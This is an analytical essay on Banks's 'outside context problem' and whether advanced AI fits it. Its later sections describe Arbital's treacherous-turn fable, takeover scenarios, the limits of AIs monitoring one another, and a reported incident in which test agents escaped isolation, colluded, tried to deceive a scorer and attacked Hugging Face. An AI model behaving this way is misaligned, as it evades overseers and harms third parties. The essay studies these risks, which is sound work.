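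Robert Duggan's *Inside the whale and outside: context problems* (2014), an essay from the Science Fiction Foundation, makes a pun by combining the phrase with the title of *Inside the Whale*, George Orwell's 1940 essay about writers and politics. The colon lets readers connect "outside" with either the whale or the context problems. Duggan's later *Inside the Whale and Outside Context Problems* (2018), a chapter in the collection *The Science Fiction of Iain M. Banks*, has no colon in its title. The pun only works for readers who already know the phrase, as readers of a book about Banks could be expected to.

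*The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M Banks Culture Novels* (2017), an article on the science fiction site Tor.com, describes an outside context problem as a "technological incursion even beyond the Culture's vast understanding". This keeps two parts of Banks's definition, the superior technology and the civilisation's lack of the ideas needed to understand it. It omits the civilisation's end, which is reasonable because the Culture survives.

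All of these authors were writing about the novels, not advising a government or a company on what to prepare for. Their work is evidence that the phrase lasted among Banks's readers and critics, but not that strategists had taken it up.

### Strategic shocks at the Pentagon

Nathan Freier's *Known Unknowns*, a monograph that the US Army War College published in November 2008, would be a likely place to find the phrase if strategists had picked it up by then. Freier, a recently retired lieutenant colonel who had helped write the Pentagon's 2005 defence strategy, warned the incoming administration to expect a "strategic shock" in its first term and blamed earlier shocks on a failure of imagination. His sixty-nine endnotes cite Rumsfeld, Taleb, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, among others, but he never mentions Banks.

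Freier therefore seems to have reached a similar idea independently, though the resemblance is weaker than it first looks. His title comes from the same remark of Rumsfeld's as "unknown unknowns", but it refers to the things people know they don't know. He thinks that strategic shocks are often predictable and that somebody has often predicted them. He complains that the Pentagon doesn't act on the predictions.

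By Freier's definition, a strategic shock catches the Department of Defense without adequate preparation and forces it to change its strategy, spending and missions. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 was a surprise but not a shock, because American planners had thought hard about how to respond when one country invaded another. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock, although they followed a clear trend. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, American embassies in East Africa in 1998 and the warship USS Cole in 2000. In Freier's account, planners considered terrorism on the scale of these earlier bombings a nuisance and nuclear terrorism a catastrophe, and gave little thought to anything in between.

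He wants them to spend more time on this middle ground. He accepts that shocks can also come from sudden breaks in a trend, as perhaps happened when the Soviet Union collapsed, and he calls these "black swans," Taleb's term. But he considers them rarer, and he mostly advises following known trends to points that planners would rather not think about.

Freier also uses the word "context", but in a different sense. He divides threats into those of "purpose", which come from an enemy's hostile designs, and those of "context", which arise without anyone intending harm. Epidemics, natural disasters and collapsing states can be threats of context. He thinks these are more dangerous because they have no single cause, are harder to track and don't respond to the usual instruments of American power. The steamship in Banks's example of an OCP would be a threat of purpose, since the Emperor's men have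 come for the island. An epidemic would be a threat of context but not an OCP, because Freier could already list epidemics as a threat in 2008.

His three worked examples are extreme, as he admits:

- An important state collapses, perhaps into a civil war in which both sides have nuclear weapons. The American military has to separate and disarm them while trying to stabilise a country where such weapons have already gone off.
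- Violence spreads inside the United States until local and state authorities can't contain it. The Pentagon has to drop many of its commitments abroad and work out when soldiers may use force against people at home.
- Rivals such as China and Russia contain the United States through markets, international institutions and selective political violence. American military superiority is of little use, because nobody gives it a legitimate reason to fight.

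Any reader of the monograph can picture these events, though all of them would be terrible and the Pentagon of 2008 may have been badly prepared for every one. Civil war, nuclear weapons and economic pressure were already familiar, and the shock would come from meeting them in an unfamiliar combination or place.

Freier does mention a case much closer to the steamship, in which a rival state could develop technology so advanced that American forces couldn't counter it, and they might get hardly any warning. He places this case at the speculative extreme, far from the ones he wants planners to study. He says some hedging against it may be prudent, but beyond a certain point hedging becomes a distraction that wastes resources.

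This advice is hard to fault. A department with a limited budget can't prepare for everything, and an official who asks for money to defend against a weapon no one can describe won't get it. The islanders would have had the same argument against diverting labour from the grain stores to guard against ships without sails. They would have been right to refuse almost every time, but refusing would still have left them helpless when the ship came.

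Freier takes a better warning from Schelling's foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on the failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor. Schelling observed that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A possibility they haven't considered seriously looks strange to them, "what looks strange is thought improbable", and they see no need to take improbable things seriously. The error persists because nobody studies the possibility long enough to make it look less strange.

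Unlike the islanders, Schelling's planners have at least thought of the attack they dismiss, so a good argument could still change their minds. Freier quotes the scenario planners Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall, who say that one mark of a strategic surprise is that it's hard to convince others it's even possible. This differs from Banks's idea, despite the resemblance, because somebody must already have thought of the surprise and tried to convince others.

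Freier wants specialists from several fields to routinely examine the worst plausible shocks and to report at a level close to the Secretary of Defense. They should describe particular events, he argues, because officials find a vivid example more compelling than a general trend. Such an office could have helped officials prepare for the 2001 attacks, which are the kind of event he has in mind. It would help less with an OCP in the strict sense, because its staff can only describe what they can conceive.

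Freier's vocabulary then spread independently of Banks. Resilience's *Review and application of SSI study* (2009) applied his scheme to peak oil, the point at which world oil production begins to fall. Geologists had been forecasting that point for decades, so it fits the description of a danger that institutions know about and neglect better than it fits that of an OCP. In a paper that also cites Freier, the Bangladesh security institute BIPSS asks whether shocks can be foreseen, and "if they are not – why are they let to unfold?" Nobody can be blamed for failing to stop something unforeseeable, so the question makes sense only if shocks are the predictable sort that Freier described.

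### Similar words in writing on AI

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, use the term "context disaster", which sounds even more like Banks's. It means a failure in which an AI's good behaviour during testing doesn't carry over once it is more capable or its situation changes. The term comes from Arbital, a reference site on alignment, whose entry *Context disaster* also calls this a "context change problem".

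The entry explains it with two barrels. If you draw a sample from one barrel, you learn about that barrel. You may also learn something about a second barrel if the two are similar, but without the usual statistical guarantee. Testing an AI while it is still fairly weak is like drawing from the first barrel, and releasing a much smarter version into the world is like drawing from the second. "Context" here means the conditions in which the AI operates, whereas for Banks it means the ideas available to a civilisation.

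The terms also differ in how surprised people should be. Arbital asks how shocked we should be, on a scale from one to ten, if an AI that behaved well in development produces bad outcomes afterwards. People who expect alignment to be difficult answer around one, because they have already named this failure and concluded that it's likely. The islanders' shock would rate a ten, and they couldn't have understood the question before the ship arrived.

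"Outside context problem" and "context disaster" probably share a word by coincidence. A note in the entry on context disasters asks readers to suggest better terminology, so the name was provisional, and "context" is an obvious word for the circumstances in which a system runs. A reader could easily mistake the entry for evidence of Banks's influence on alignment research. A writer who confuses the two terms would also get the practical advice wrong, since researchers can, at least in principle, test for a context disaster by changing the conditions and watching what the AI does.

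*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) addresses a related question by distinguishing exogenous shocks, which arrive from outside a system, from endogenous shocks, which arise within it. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would mostly be an endogenous shock, because it would amplify the abilities, aims and forms of coordination that people already have, though it would still behave like an external shock to any particular company, market or state. Without dismissing the more familiar picture of AGI as an outside threat, the paper argues that it is incomplete, because such a threat would do the most damage where a society's institutions were already fragile.

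This distinction is about where a shock comes from, whereas "outside" in Banks's phrase is about what people can conceive. The two often go together, as in the island story, where the ship comes from over the horizon and is beyond anything the tribe could have imagined, but they don't have to. If an islander had invented gunpowder, the explosion would have come from inside the tribe and still been outside its context.

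AI researchers have also used the novel without using the phrase. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) collects decisions that machines make in books and films, to help improve robots' behaviour. Its entry for *Excession* has a ship called the Experiencing A Significant Gravitas Shortfall entering a bubble of space where known physics doesn't apply. This doesn't match other accounts of the plot, so the entry is a poor guide to the book. It criticises the ship for exceeding the "standard risk parameters" that most Minds accept, and similar entries criticise a damaged spacecraft for attempting a landing and a robot for cutting across traffic. The criticism of the robot is fair, because anyone can estimate the chance of a collision, but the Minds had no such parameters for dealing with the sphere.

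### From the end of a civilisation to a business risk

John Spacey's undated *What is an Outside Context Problem?*, on the business reference site Simplicable, lists the term as a business risk, alongside refinancing risk, seasonal risk, taxation risk and the weather. This is the clearest example of how far the phrase's meaning can drift, though one entry can't establish a general trend.

Four events show what each of these uses would include. The last is an invented example of the ordinary kind of business risk.

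| Event | Had those affected thought of it? | Had they prepared for it? | What it did to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steamship reaches the island | No | No | Ended their independence |
| The 2001 attacks, for the Pentagon | Some people had | Not adequately | Forced it to change its strategy and missions |
| Iraq invades Kuwait, for the Pentagon | Yes | Yes | Required a large response of a familiar kind |
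| A tax rises, for a small company | Yes | Perhaps not | Cost it money |

Only the steamship is an outside context problem (OCP) in Banks's sense. Freier's definition of a strategic shock also covers the 2001 attacks. If an OCP is any disruption that an organisation failed to plan for, then the tax rise also qualifies if the company overlooked it.

The wider use has some merit. Few organisations will ever face the end of their civilisation, and a manager who uses the phrase to get colleagues to question their assumptions is helping them. It also preserves Banks's point that whether something is an OCP depends on whom it happens to. For example, a new technology that ruins one firm may be one that another firm has spent ten years developing.

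But the wider use drops both the missing idea and the gap in power, which made the island story worth telling. Without the missing idea, every OCP looks in hindsight like a planning failure, and people naturally look for whoever should have planned for it. That is often fair to the Pentagon, which had Freier's trend available before 2001. Blaming the islanders' chief would be unfair, because the islanders had no concept of a steamship, and punishing him would not help them understand one.

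Leaving out the gap in power makes recovery look too easy. The Pentagon could learn from 2001 because it survived, with a larger budget and time to reorganise. Freier could write for the next defence team because there would be one. Most advice on business risk likewise assumes that the company will survive to hold a review. The Emperor's men left the islanders no such opportunity, and a reader who knows the phrase only from a list of business risks would have no reason to expect that.

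## Whether advanced AI fits the definition

An AI as capable as a Mind would certainly bring the gap in power that an outside context problem (OCP) requires. It is much less clear that we would have no idea of such an AI before it arrived, since Banks included a sentient Internet in his 1997 list of candidates for humanity's next OCP.

People have discussed machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, for decades, whereas Banks's islanders had never heard of steamships before one arrived. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than its makers could design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction written around 2016, quotes Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". Eliezer Yudkowsky,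 one of the founders of AI alignment research, has been warning of the danger for almost two decades, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*

Another objection is that people are building advanced AI themselves. A review on Lawfare, a site about national security law, describes how companies might do this, for instance by building AI systems that automate AI research. People can build a thing without understanding it, as an islander who stumbled on gunpowder would have done, which weakens the objection. But the builders can test the system, slow down or stop, whereas the tribe had no say in what the Emperor's shipyards produced.

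Someone can accept all this and still expect a catastrophe, because whether AI is an OCP is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. The essay Keep The Future Human bases its prediction that we will lose control of AI on dynamics it calls "well enough understood" and on analogies with earlier technologies.

### The Aztecs and the guns

The best case for calling superintelligence an outside context problem is that we can see it coming but can't see what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their chapter on how humanity would lose opens with Aztec warriors watching the first Spanish boats approach. One warrior wonders if the strangers might be more dangerous than their numbers suggest, and his friend demands to know exactly how they could win. The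 first warrior, whom they call an unreasonably good guesser, suggests that the strangers might point a long stick at people who then fall over dead. His friend finds this ridiculous and waits on the shore with his obsidian-bladed sword.

The scene is very like Banks's island, down to the sticks, but the Aztecs know more than the islanders. They know about big boats, though this one is bigger, and they expect a battle. The islanders have no idea of the ship or the empire behind it. The only thing the Aztecs don't know about is the gun, and one of them guesses even that. His trouble is partly that, as Schelling described, people mistake a strange possibility for an improbable one.

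The Spectator's *The end is nigh* points out that sceptics in the book's stories scoff at a wiser character "shortly before they die horribly". The parable is persuasive partly because the reader already knows about guns. A warrior who demanded details whenever he heard a rumour about a strange boat would usually have been right, but the story shows only the time he was wrong.

In the real conquest, Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred men and took the Aztec capital two years later with the help of tens of thousands of native allies and a smallpox epidemic. Guns alone would not have been enough. The smallpox fits Banks's term better than the guns do, and the Spanish did not understand how it worked either.

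Yudkowsky and Soares have a more careful version of the argument, in which surprise depends on how well the losing side knows the rules. In tic-tac-toe, a person can learn every possible game, so nothing is surprising. In chess, a stronger player makes moves you didn't foresee, but afterwards you can see why you lost under the rules. With the guns, you didn't know the rules allowed such a thing. Their other example is a refrigerator design sent back a thousand years. A blacksmith could build it from the drawings but would still be surprised when cold air came out, because he wouldn't know that a gas cools as it expands.

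The chess and gun examples support different conclusions. We can be confident of losing to a chess program without knowing its moves, because it has beaten so many people under rules we understand. Chess therefore shows a gap in power with no missing idea. The gun and refrigerator examples do involve a missing idea, but there is much less evidence to support applying them to AI, since nobody has a record of games against a superintelligence. The authors concede that an AI with only hired people to help it may have no great physical superweapons within reach. They expect surprises to come instead from biology and the human brain, where scientists know far less about the consequences of the underlying rules. They say a superintelligence might or might not find "reasoning illusions" that reliably make people think wrongly, as optical illusions make them see wrongly.

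For readers who think this is cheating, the book argues that humanity would lose even if the enemy had nothing science can't already explain. A blade of grass is a solar-powered factory that copies itself, so such factories are possible. A mind that understood DNA well enough could design new ones, order the DNA from a commercial laboratory and pay somebody to mix the vials. At 10,000 times human speed, a thousand years of thinking would take about five weeks. The book's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on AI being an outside context problem, although the book argues that the real attack would be stranger than this one.

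They cite protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, as evidence that sceptics underestimate what intelligence can do. In 2006 Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which a superintelligence solved an easy version of the problem, and critics called this fantasy. By 2022 DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which are nowhere near superintelligent, had solved most of the hard version. This is a fair point about the critics, but it also shows that a person named the development sixteen years ahead. Yudkowsky has made wrong predictions too. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls him claiming that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

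Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* replies that thinking faster isn't enough. An AI that has to run experiments must deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that respond to it, and some complex systems are impossible to predict efficiently, however clever the predictor. This is a good objection to the idea that a superintelligence could steer the whole world according to plan. It is a weaker objection to the threat of a new weapon, since the Spanish didn't need to predict the Aztec economy to use guns against the Aztecs.

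The missing idea could also be about what to ask an AI for. Conitzer, a computer scientist, imagines ants that have aligned humans with their wishes. The humans build bridges and defend the nest, because ants can conceive of those tasks, but the humans never get to investigate the world scientifically. The ants lose something they had no concept of, even though nobody attacks them. If he is right, a superintelligence could do exactly what we tell it and still be outside our concepts.

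### Known to specialists, strange to governments

Another argument for calling advanced AI an outside context problem rests on who is familiar with the idea, rather than on weapons. Something that AI researchers discuss every day could still surprise a cabinet. The think tank Centre for Future Generations considers it plausible that AI matching or exceeding humans at most economically useful cognitive work will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. Its report *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that awareness of frontier AI "remains uneven" across European governments and institutions.

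Although awareness of advanced AI is uneven, some institutions have already considered it. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, discusses when AGI might arrive. It compares company leaders' short estimates with a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 machine learning researchers, who gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, worked with a think tank on the scenarios in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* in March 2025. Because it has held workshops on the danger, the Canadian government can't claim that it was inconceivable.

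A society that had thought of the danger might still have left it out of its working plans. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a budget conference in May 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that they now expected it the following year. The Commission already had the idea, but there was no reason for a seven-year budget to cover something thirty years away, and that budget was still in force when the expected date changed.

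This is close to one of Freier's strategic shocks. He proposes having specialists report to senior officials, which might have helped the Commission but not the islanders, because the island had no specialist to advise the chief.

### Why good behaviour in tests may not last

Alignment researchers have described in detail one way AI could go wrong, the context disaster. Arbital contrasts it with what the philosopher John Danaher called the safety test objection, which holds that developers can ensure an AI poses no existential threat to humanity by testing it rigorously in a constrained environment and releasing it only if it behaves well.

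Arbital's answer uses a deliberately simple fable. The numbers here are invented and are not in the original. In the fable, programmers want an AI that makes people happy, so they train it to produce smiles.

1. While the AI is weak, its best plan is to do its job well. This produces a hundred smiles a day, and everyone is pleased.
2. It gets some robot arms and finds that tickling people works better. The programmers are alarmed and change its goal to rule out tickling.
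3. It learns about heroin, which would produce ten thousand smiles a day. The programmers have never ruled this out, because the AI has never had the option.
4. It also knows by now that the programmers change its goal when they dislike its plans. If it gave anyone heroin today, they would stop it. It therefore behaves impeccably until they can't.

The AI works the same way at every step, choosing the plan that produces the most smiles, but each time it has a longer list to choose from. The programmers' correction makes the situation look better than it is, because it blocks one route to unwanted smiles but leaves the AI's incentive to find another. More generally, when a goal only approximates what people want, searching harder for the highest-scoring plan tends to find the plans for which the approximation is worst. Arbital calls this Goodhart's Curse.

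The entry uses notation to distinguish the danger in step three from the danger in step four. V measures how good an outcome is by human values, where zero is the value of never having run the AI. The AI picks one plan while it is weak and another once it is strong. The programmers and the AI each have an expectation of V.

| | Programmers' expectation, early plan | AI's expectation, early plan | AI's expectation, later plan |
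|---|---|---|---|
| More options | V > 0 | V > 0 | V < 0 |
| Treacherous turn | V > 0 | V < 0 | V < 0 |

In the top row, the AI behaves well and has no hidden plan, and the harm comes from options it gets later. In the bottom row, it already knows that its course will end badly for us. The programmers' column is the same in both rows, and would be the same for an AI that was going to stay beneficial. Arbital has a third class for everything else that might go wrong when a system does more computation, such as an AI that starts to consider stranger hypotheses and lets tiny chances of enormous effects dominate its decisions.

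Yudkowsky compares testing a deceptive AI to testing a possible con man. Suppose that on Wednesday a stranger will either give you a billion dollars or use the transaction to rob you of ten billion. On Tuesday you ask him for five dollars several times, and he hands it over each time. An honest man and a con man were equally likely to do that, so if you thought there was a ten per cent chance he was a con man before you asked, you should still think so after he has paid.

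Danaher worried that on this view no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky agrees that outward behaviour over a short period can't rule one out, and says that developers should look elsewhere, for example by monitoring the AI's thoughts for the first intention to hide them. That seems right for an AI that is already a good strategist. A weaker AI's behaviour is better evidence, because the AI may not understand what its developers want to see, or may not be able to fake it. The tickling was a real warning, and the programmers were wrong to treat it as a fault they had repaired.

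Adler, in his review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more familiar example, landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere, and NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander and more than a hundred million dollars, apparently because it had not anticipated those conditions well enough. The crash was not an outside context problem, because engineers know that landers crash and that their tests are imperfect, and they spend most of their effort dealing with both.

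The same goes for a context disaster, since researchers already know about this type of failure, though they may still fail to stop it. The two ideas can also overlap, because a person may expect a strong AI to find a harmful plan without knowing what the plan will be, much as an Aztec might have expected to lose without ever imagining a gun.

### How surprised forecasters have been

If AI were taking informed people completely by surprise, it should show in their forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks their answers to 38 questions that were settled by mid-2025, and finds the two groups about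 equally accurate overall. On AI, both guessed too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
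| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3 per cent, so they were badly wrong about it. The four results together are less damning than they look, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 would have been wrong about all of them.

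The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, within nine months, both groups on its standing panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact. In that survey, from April and May 2026, the median expert still put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. An AI counts as AGI only if it outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results.

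These are large errors about timing, but somebody wrote the Olympiad question in 2022, and every forecaster understood it. An islander who gave a steamship a one-in-forty-three chance of arriving within three years would already have had the idea of a steamship, which the rest of his tribe lacked. The tournament can't test the claim that a superintelligence would use means nobody has thought of, because nobody could have written a question about them.

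Rising test scores also leave room for disagreement about what they mean. A chief could have measured every boat that passed his island and seen that they were getting longer, without learning anything about guns. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes significant disagreement over what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply. It ran a pilot survey with FRI to find out where experts differ most. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would speed up in several hypothetical cases, and how this would affect society.

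### Warnings and sea monsters

The measurable trends do support another reply, that we will get warnings. If abilities grow step by step, a system that can cause a small disaster should come before one that can cause a large one. OpenAI reported an incident of this kind in August 2026, after its agents had jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a single AI and a very fast rise in ability without justifying either. Their argument does depend on something like these assumptions, because if many systems improve slowly, people can learn from the failures of the early ones, and humanity doesn't have to get everything right at the first attempt.

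The possibility of a treacherous turn weakens this reply but does not refute it. More capable systems may hide misbehavior that clumsy ones will reveal, so an absence of incidents would be less reassuring as systems improved. Warnings are most useful while systems are still clumsy enough to fail in embarrassing ways, and they help only if somebody addresses more than the particular incident.

Critics also object that the discussion is vague. New Statesman (2025) compares the superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to H. P. Lovecraft's monster Cthulhu, "unknowable, indescribable". Lindsay, in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds definitions of AGI "all over the map", from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, compares such talk to old charts marked "here be dragons". A sailor who believed them might load his ship with spells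 and spears, when the real dangers were storms and sharks. The spears might work on a shark, but only by luck.

Calling AI an OCP makes this worse if it excuses people from giving reasons. When a critic asks how the AI would win, someone could answer "you couldn't possibly imagine it" just as easily about a harmless machine. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid this problem, because they say which sciences they expect the surprises to come from and offer a second argument that uses only known sciences. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute where Yudkowsky works, says that a superintelligence could develop technologies "we would have a hard time imagining now". This is a reasonable prediction about technology, but it would be a poor reason to accept any particular account of doom.

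### Which sense of the term fits

On the strict reading, a danger that people have already named can't be an outside context problem (OCP), so the arrival of superintelligence isn't one, because people have discussed it for decades. The examples of the guns and the refrigerator support applying the strict sense only to a superintelligence's methods, and only if some of those methods turn out to be beyond present science. The argument about DNA and mail-order laboratories supports only the claim of a gap in power between a superintelligence and humans.

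On the looser reading, advanced AI is an outside context problem if people understand too little about it to do anything useful. Conitzer's ants support this view, because they had no concept of what they should have asked for. The context disaster argument counts against it, because it gives developers something to look for. Early warnings and people's ability to decide not to build advanced AI also count against it.

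Governments' uneven awareness of advanced AI justifies calling it an outside context problem only in the broad sense used in lists of business risks, where the term means anything an organisation failed to plan for. The forecasting record alone doesn't justify even that. Well-informed people predicted roughly the right developments but expected them later than they came, which is uncertainty in Knight's sense.

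## What the plot can show about trusting unsupervised AI

The Minds in *Excession* mean well, no human can overrule them, and a few of them secretly provoke a war. Some readers find the story reassuring, because other Minds uncovered the plot and the Culture carried on. Others are alarmed that machines that cared about suffering lied to nearly everyone and got people killed. A sceptic can reply to both that Banks invented these events, so they aren't evidence about real AI.

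### The case for reassurance

Other Minds uncovered the plot even though nobody had the job of investigating the conspirators. The war soon ended, and the Attitude Adjuster killed itself. Human inspectors would have struggled to do as well. If there are many superintelligences of roughly equal power, a few rogues have to evade or overcome all the others, which the conspirators in the novel fail to do.

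The rest of the series supports this reading. Chris Brown, a professor of international relations, calls the Culture a genuine utopia under "amazingly benign" Minds (*Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata*, 2012). His 2001 article in *Millennium* on the Culture's interventions also treated it as a liberal utopia. Norman argues that the structure which gives the Culture's people their freedom could just as well serve an empire, and that the Culture avoids this by constantly examining itself. If he is right, the sceptical Minds' suspicion was part of what a healthy society does all the time rather than a lucky accident.

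Minds in *Excession* do harm people, although Alan Jacobs writes in a 2009 essay for The New Atlantis that "no Mind ever harms a person". The Attitude Adjuster lets the Affronters into Pittance, where they murder Gestra Ishmethit. The Grey Area tortures a retired soldier to death. The Killing Time destroys at least five warships that had been deceived, and the Culture counts their Minds as persons. Jacobs has in mind HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and it's true that no Mind in *Excession* turns on the people living inside it.

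The ending is also less comforting than it looks. The Attitude Adjuster suffered for what it did, but the fate of the Minds that planned the war is unclear. The stolen fleet surrendered because the Sleeper Service had a secret fleet of its own, so one unsupervised project rescued the Culture from another. If the Sleeper Service had been as wrong about the Affront as it was about the Excession, nobody could have stopped it.

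Jacobs himself has doubts about the Minds' judgement. He notices that events often surprise them, and that they failed to foresee the civil war they set off in *Look to Windward*. He infers that their power is mostly the power to control. They can predict people who use the Culture's drugs and speak Marain, a language the Minds designed to shape its speakers' thinking, but they are much worse at predicting outsiders. Even this may be too generous, because the Sleeper Service misjudged Dajeil, who had lived aboard it for forty years. Either way, the Minds' long record of running comfortable homes is weak evidence of good judgement about starting wars.

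Banks was more cautious than some of his admirers. In an interview quoted by Jacobs, Science Fiction Weekly asked Banks whether gods would actually be like his Minds, and he replied, "If we're lucky."

### How much protection numbers give

The hopeful reading depends on many AIs being able to check one another. An example with invented numbers shows what that requires.

Suppose 20 observers each have a 10 per cent chance of catching a plot, independently of the others. The plot escapes any one observer 90 per cent of the time, but it escapes all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). The group therefore has about an 88 per cent chance of catching it.

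Now suppose that half the time all 20 share a blind spot, so that none of them can see the plot. The other half of the time, they do as well as before. The plot then escapes about 56 per cent of the time. In general, if s is the chance of a shared blind spot, p is each observer's chance of success without one, and n is the number of observers, then

chance of escape = s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but s does not change, so the plot will still go undetected at least half the time, however many observers you add.

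Most of the damage comes from the observers failing together. The blind spot also makes each observer worse on average, cutting its chance of success from 10 per cent to 5. To correct for that, suppose each one has a 20 per cent chance when there is no blind spot, which brings the average back up to 10. The plot still escapes about 51 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that an observer who notices a plot will report it. If nine in ten of those who notice keep quiet or join in, each observer has only a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot.

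| Assumption | Chance of escaping 20 observers | Chance of escaping 100 observers |
|---|---|---|
| All independent, and all report what they notice | 12% | less than 0.01% |
| A shared blind spot half the time | 56% | 50% |
| Independent, but only one in ten of those who notice reports it | 82% | 37% |

The Culture has an enormous number of Minds, but the chance of discovering the plot depended on how many were looking. The conspirators chose who received their messages, and most Minds were busy with other things. If only two were watching, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of discovering the plot, it would go undetected 81 per cent of the time. The Minds also shared at least one blind spot, because all of them thought private correspondence was normal and prying into a colleague's thoughts was disgraceful.

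Even an observer who notices a plot and speaks up may be too late to stop it. The sceptical Minds had doubts before the theft at Pittance but didn't prevent it. So even if a plot will probably be found out, it may not be stopped, and people who rely on AIs to check one another usually want assurance that it will be.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Real AI systems had a chance to check one another in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working through a task by itself. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI models can attack software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

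For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI. They pieced the events together from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both of which study AI risks.

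The trouble started with tasks that no agent could do. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the test requires. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a message asking others for ideas. Within a few hours, more than fifty agents were posting. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

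The agents quickly worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would examine their records and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days trying to make cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to get the answers.

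As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up a check of that kind, so much of the concealment was aimed at something that didn't exist. An agent could have got full marks by handing in the answer it already had. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that AIs will behave better if they think someone is watching, because these agents tried to fool the watcher.

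The agents organised themselves well enough to make progress that none would have made alone. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work further down. Some acted as recruiters, pressing agents with nearly exhausted budgets to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

Hardly any of the agents acted as a check on the others. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and unrelated to their assigned tasks, but took part because they expected it to help the shared effort and were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, but its refusal didn't stop the rest. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*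 on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

OpenAI had an early warning on 4 July, when agents accidentally caused an outage by generating too much traffic on similar boards, which they had been using during training since May. OpenAI investigated, wiped the messages and restarted its tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were writing to one another again. Most of the attackers stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

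### What the incident can't tell us about the Minds

The agents were much more alike than the Minds are. About 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of a single internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a group is bound to share blind spots, so its failure to check itself is weak evidence about a more varied group. The Minds have different temperaments, friends and grudges, and the conspiracy is exposed partly because of these differences. But a company that runs thousands of copies of one model has a group like the agents, and it shouldn't count each copy as a separate observer.

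The motives differ even more, since the conspirators wanted to end the Affront's cruelty and the agents wanted to pass a test. The incident therefore can't show what well-meaning AIs would do without supervision. The agents also didn't set out to deceive people as the conspirators did. In a separate summary with the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) says that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and that they were trying to hide evidence from the scorer.

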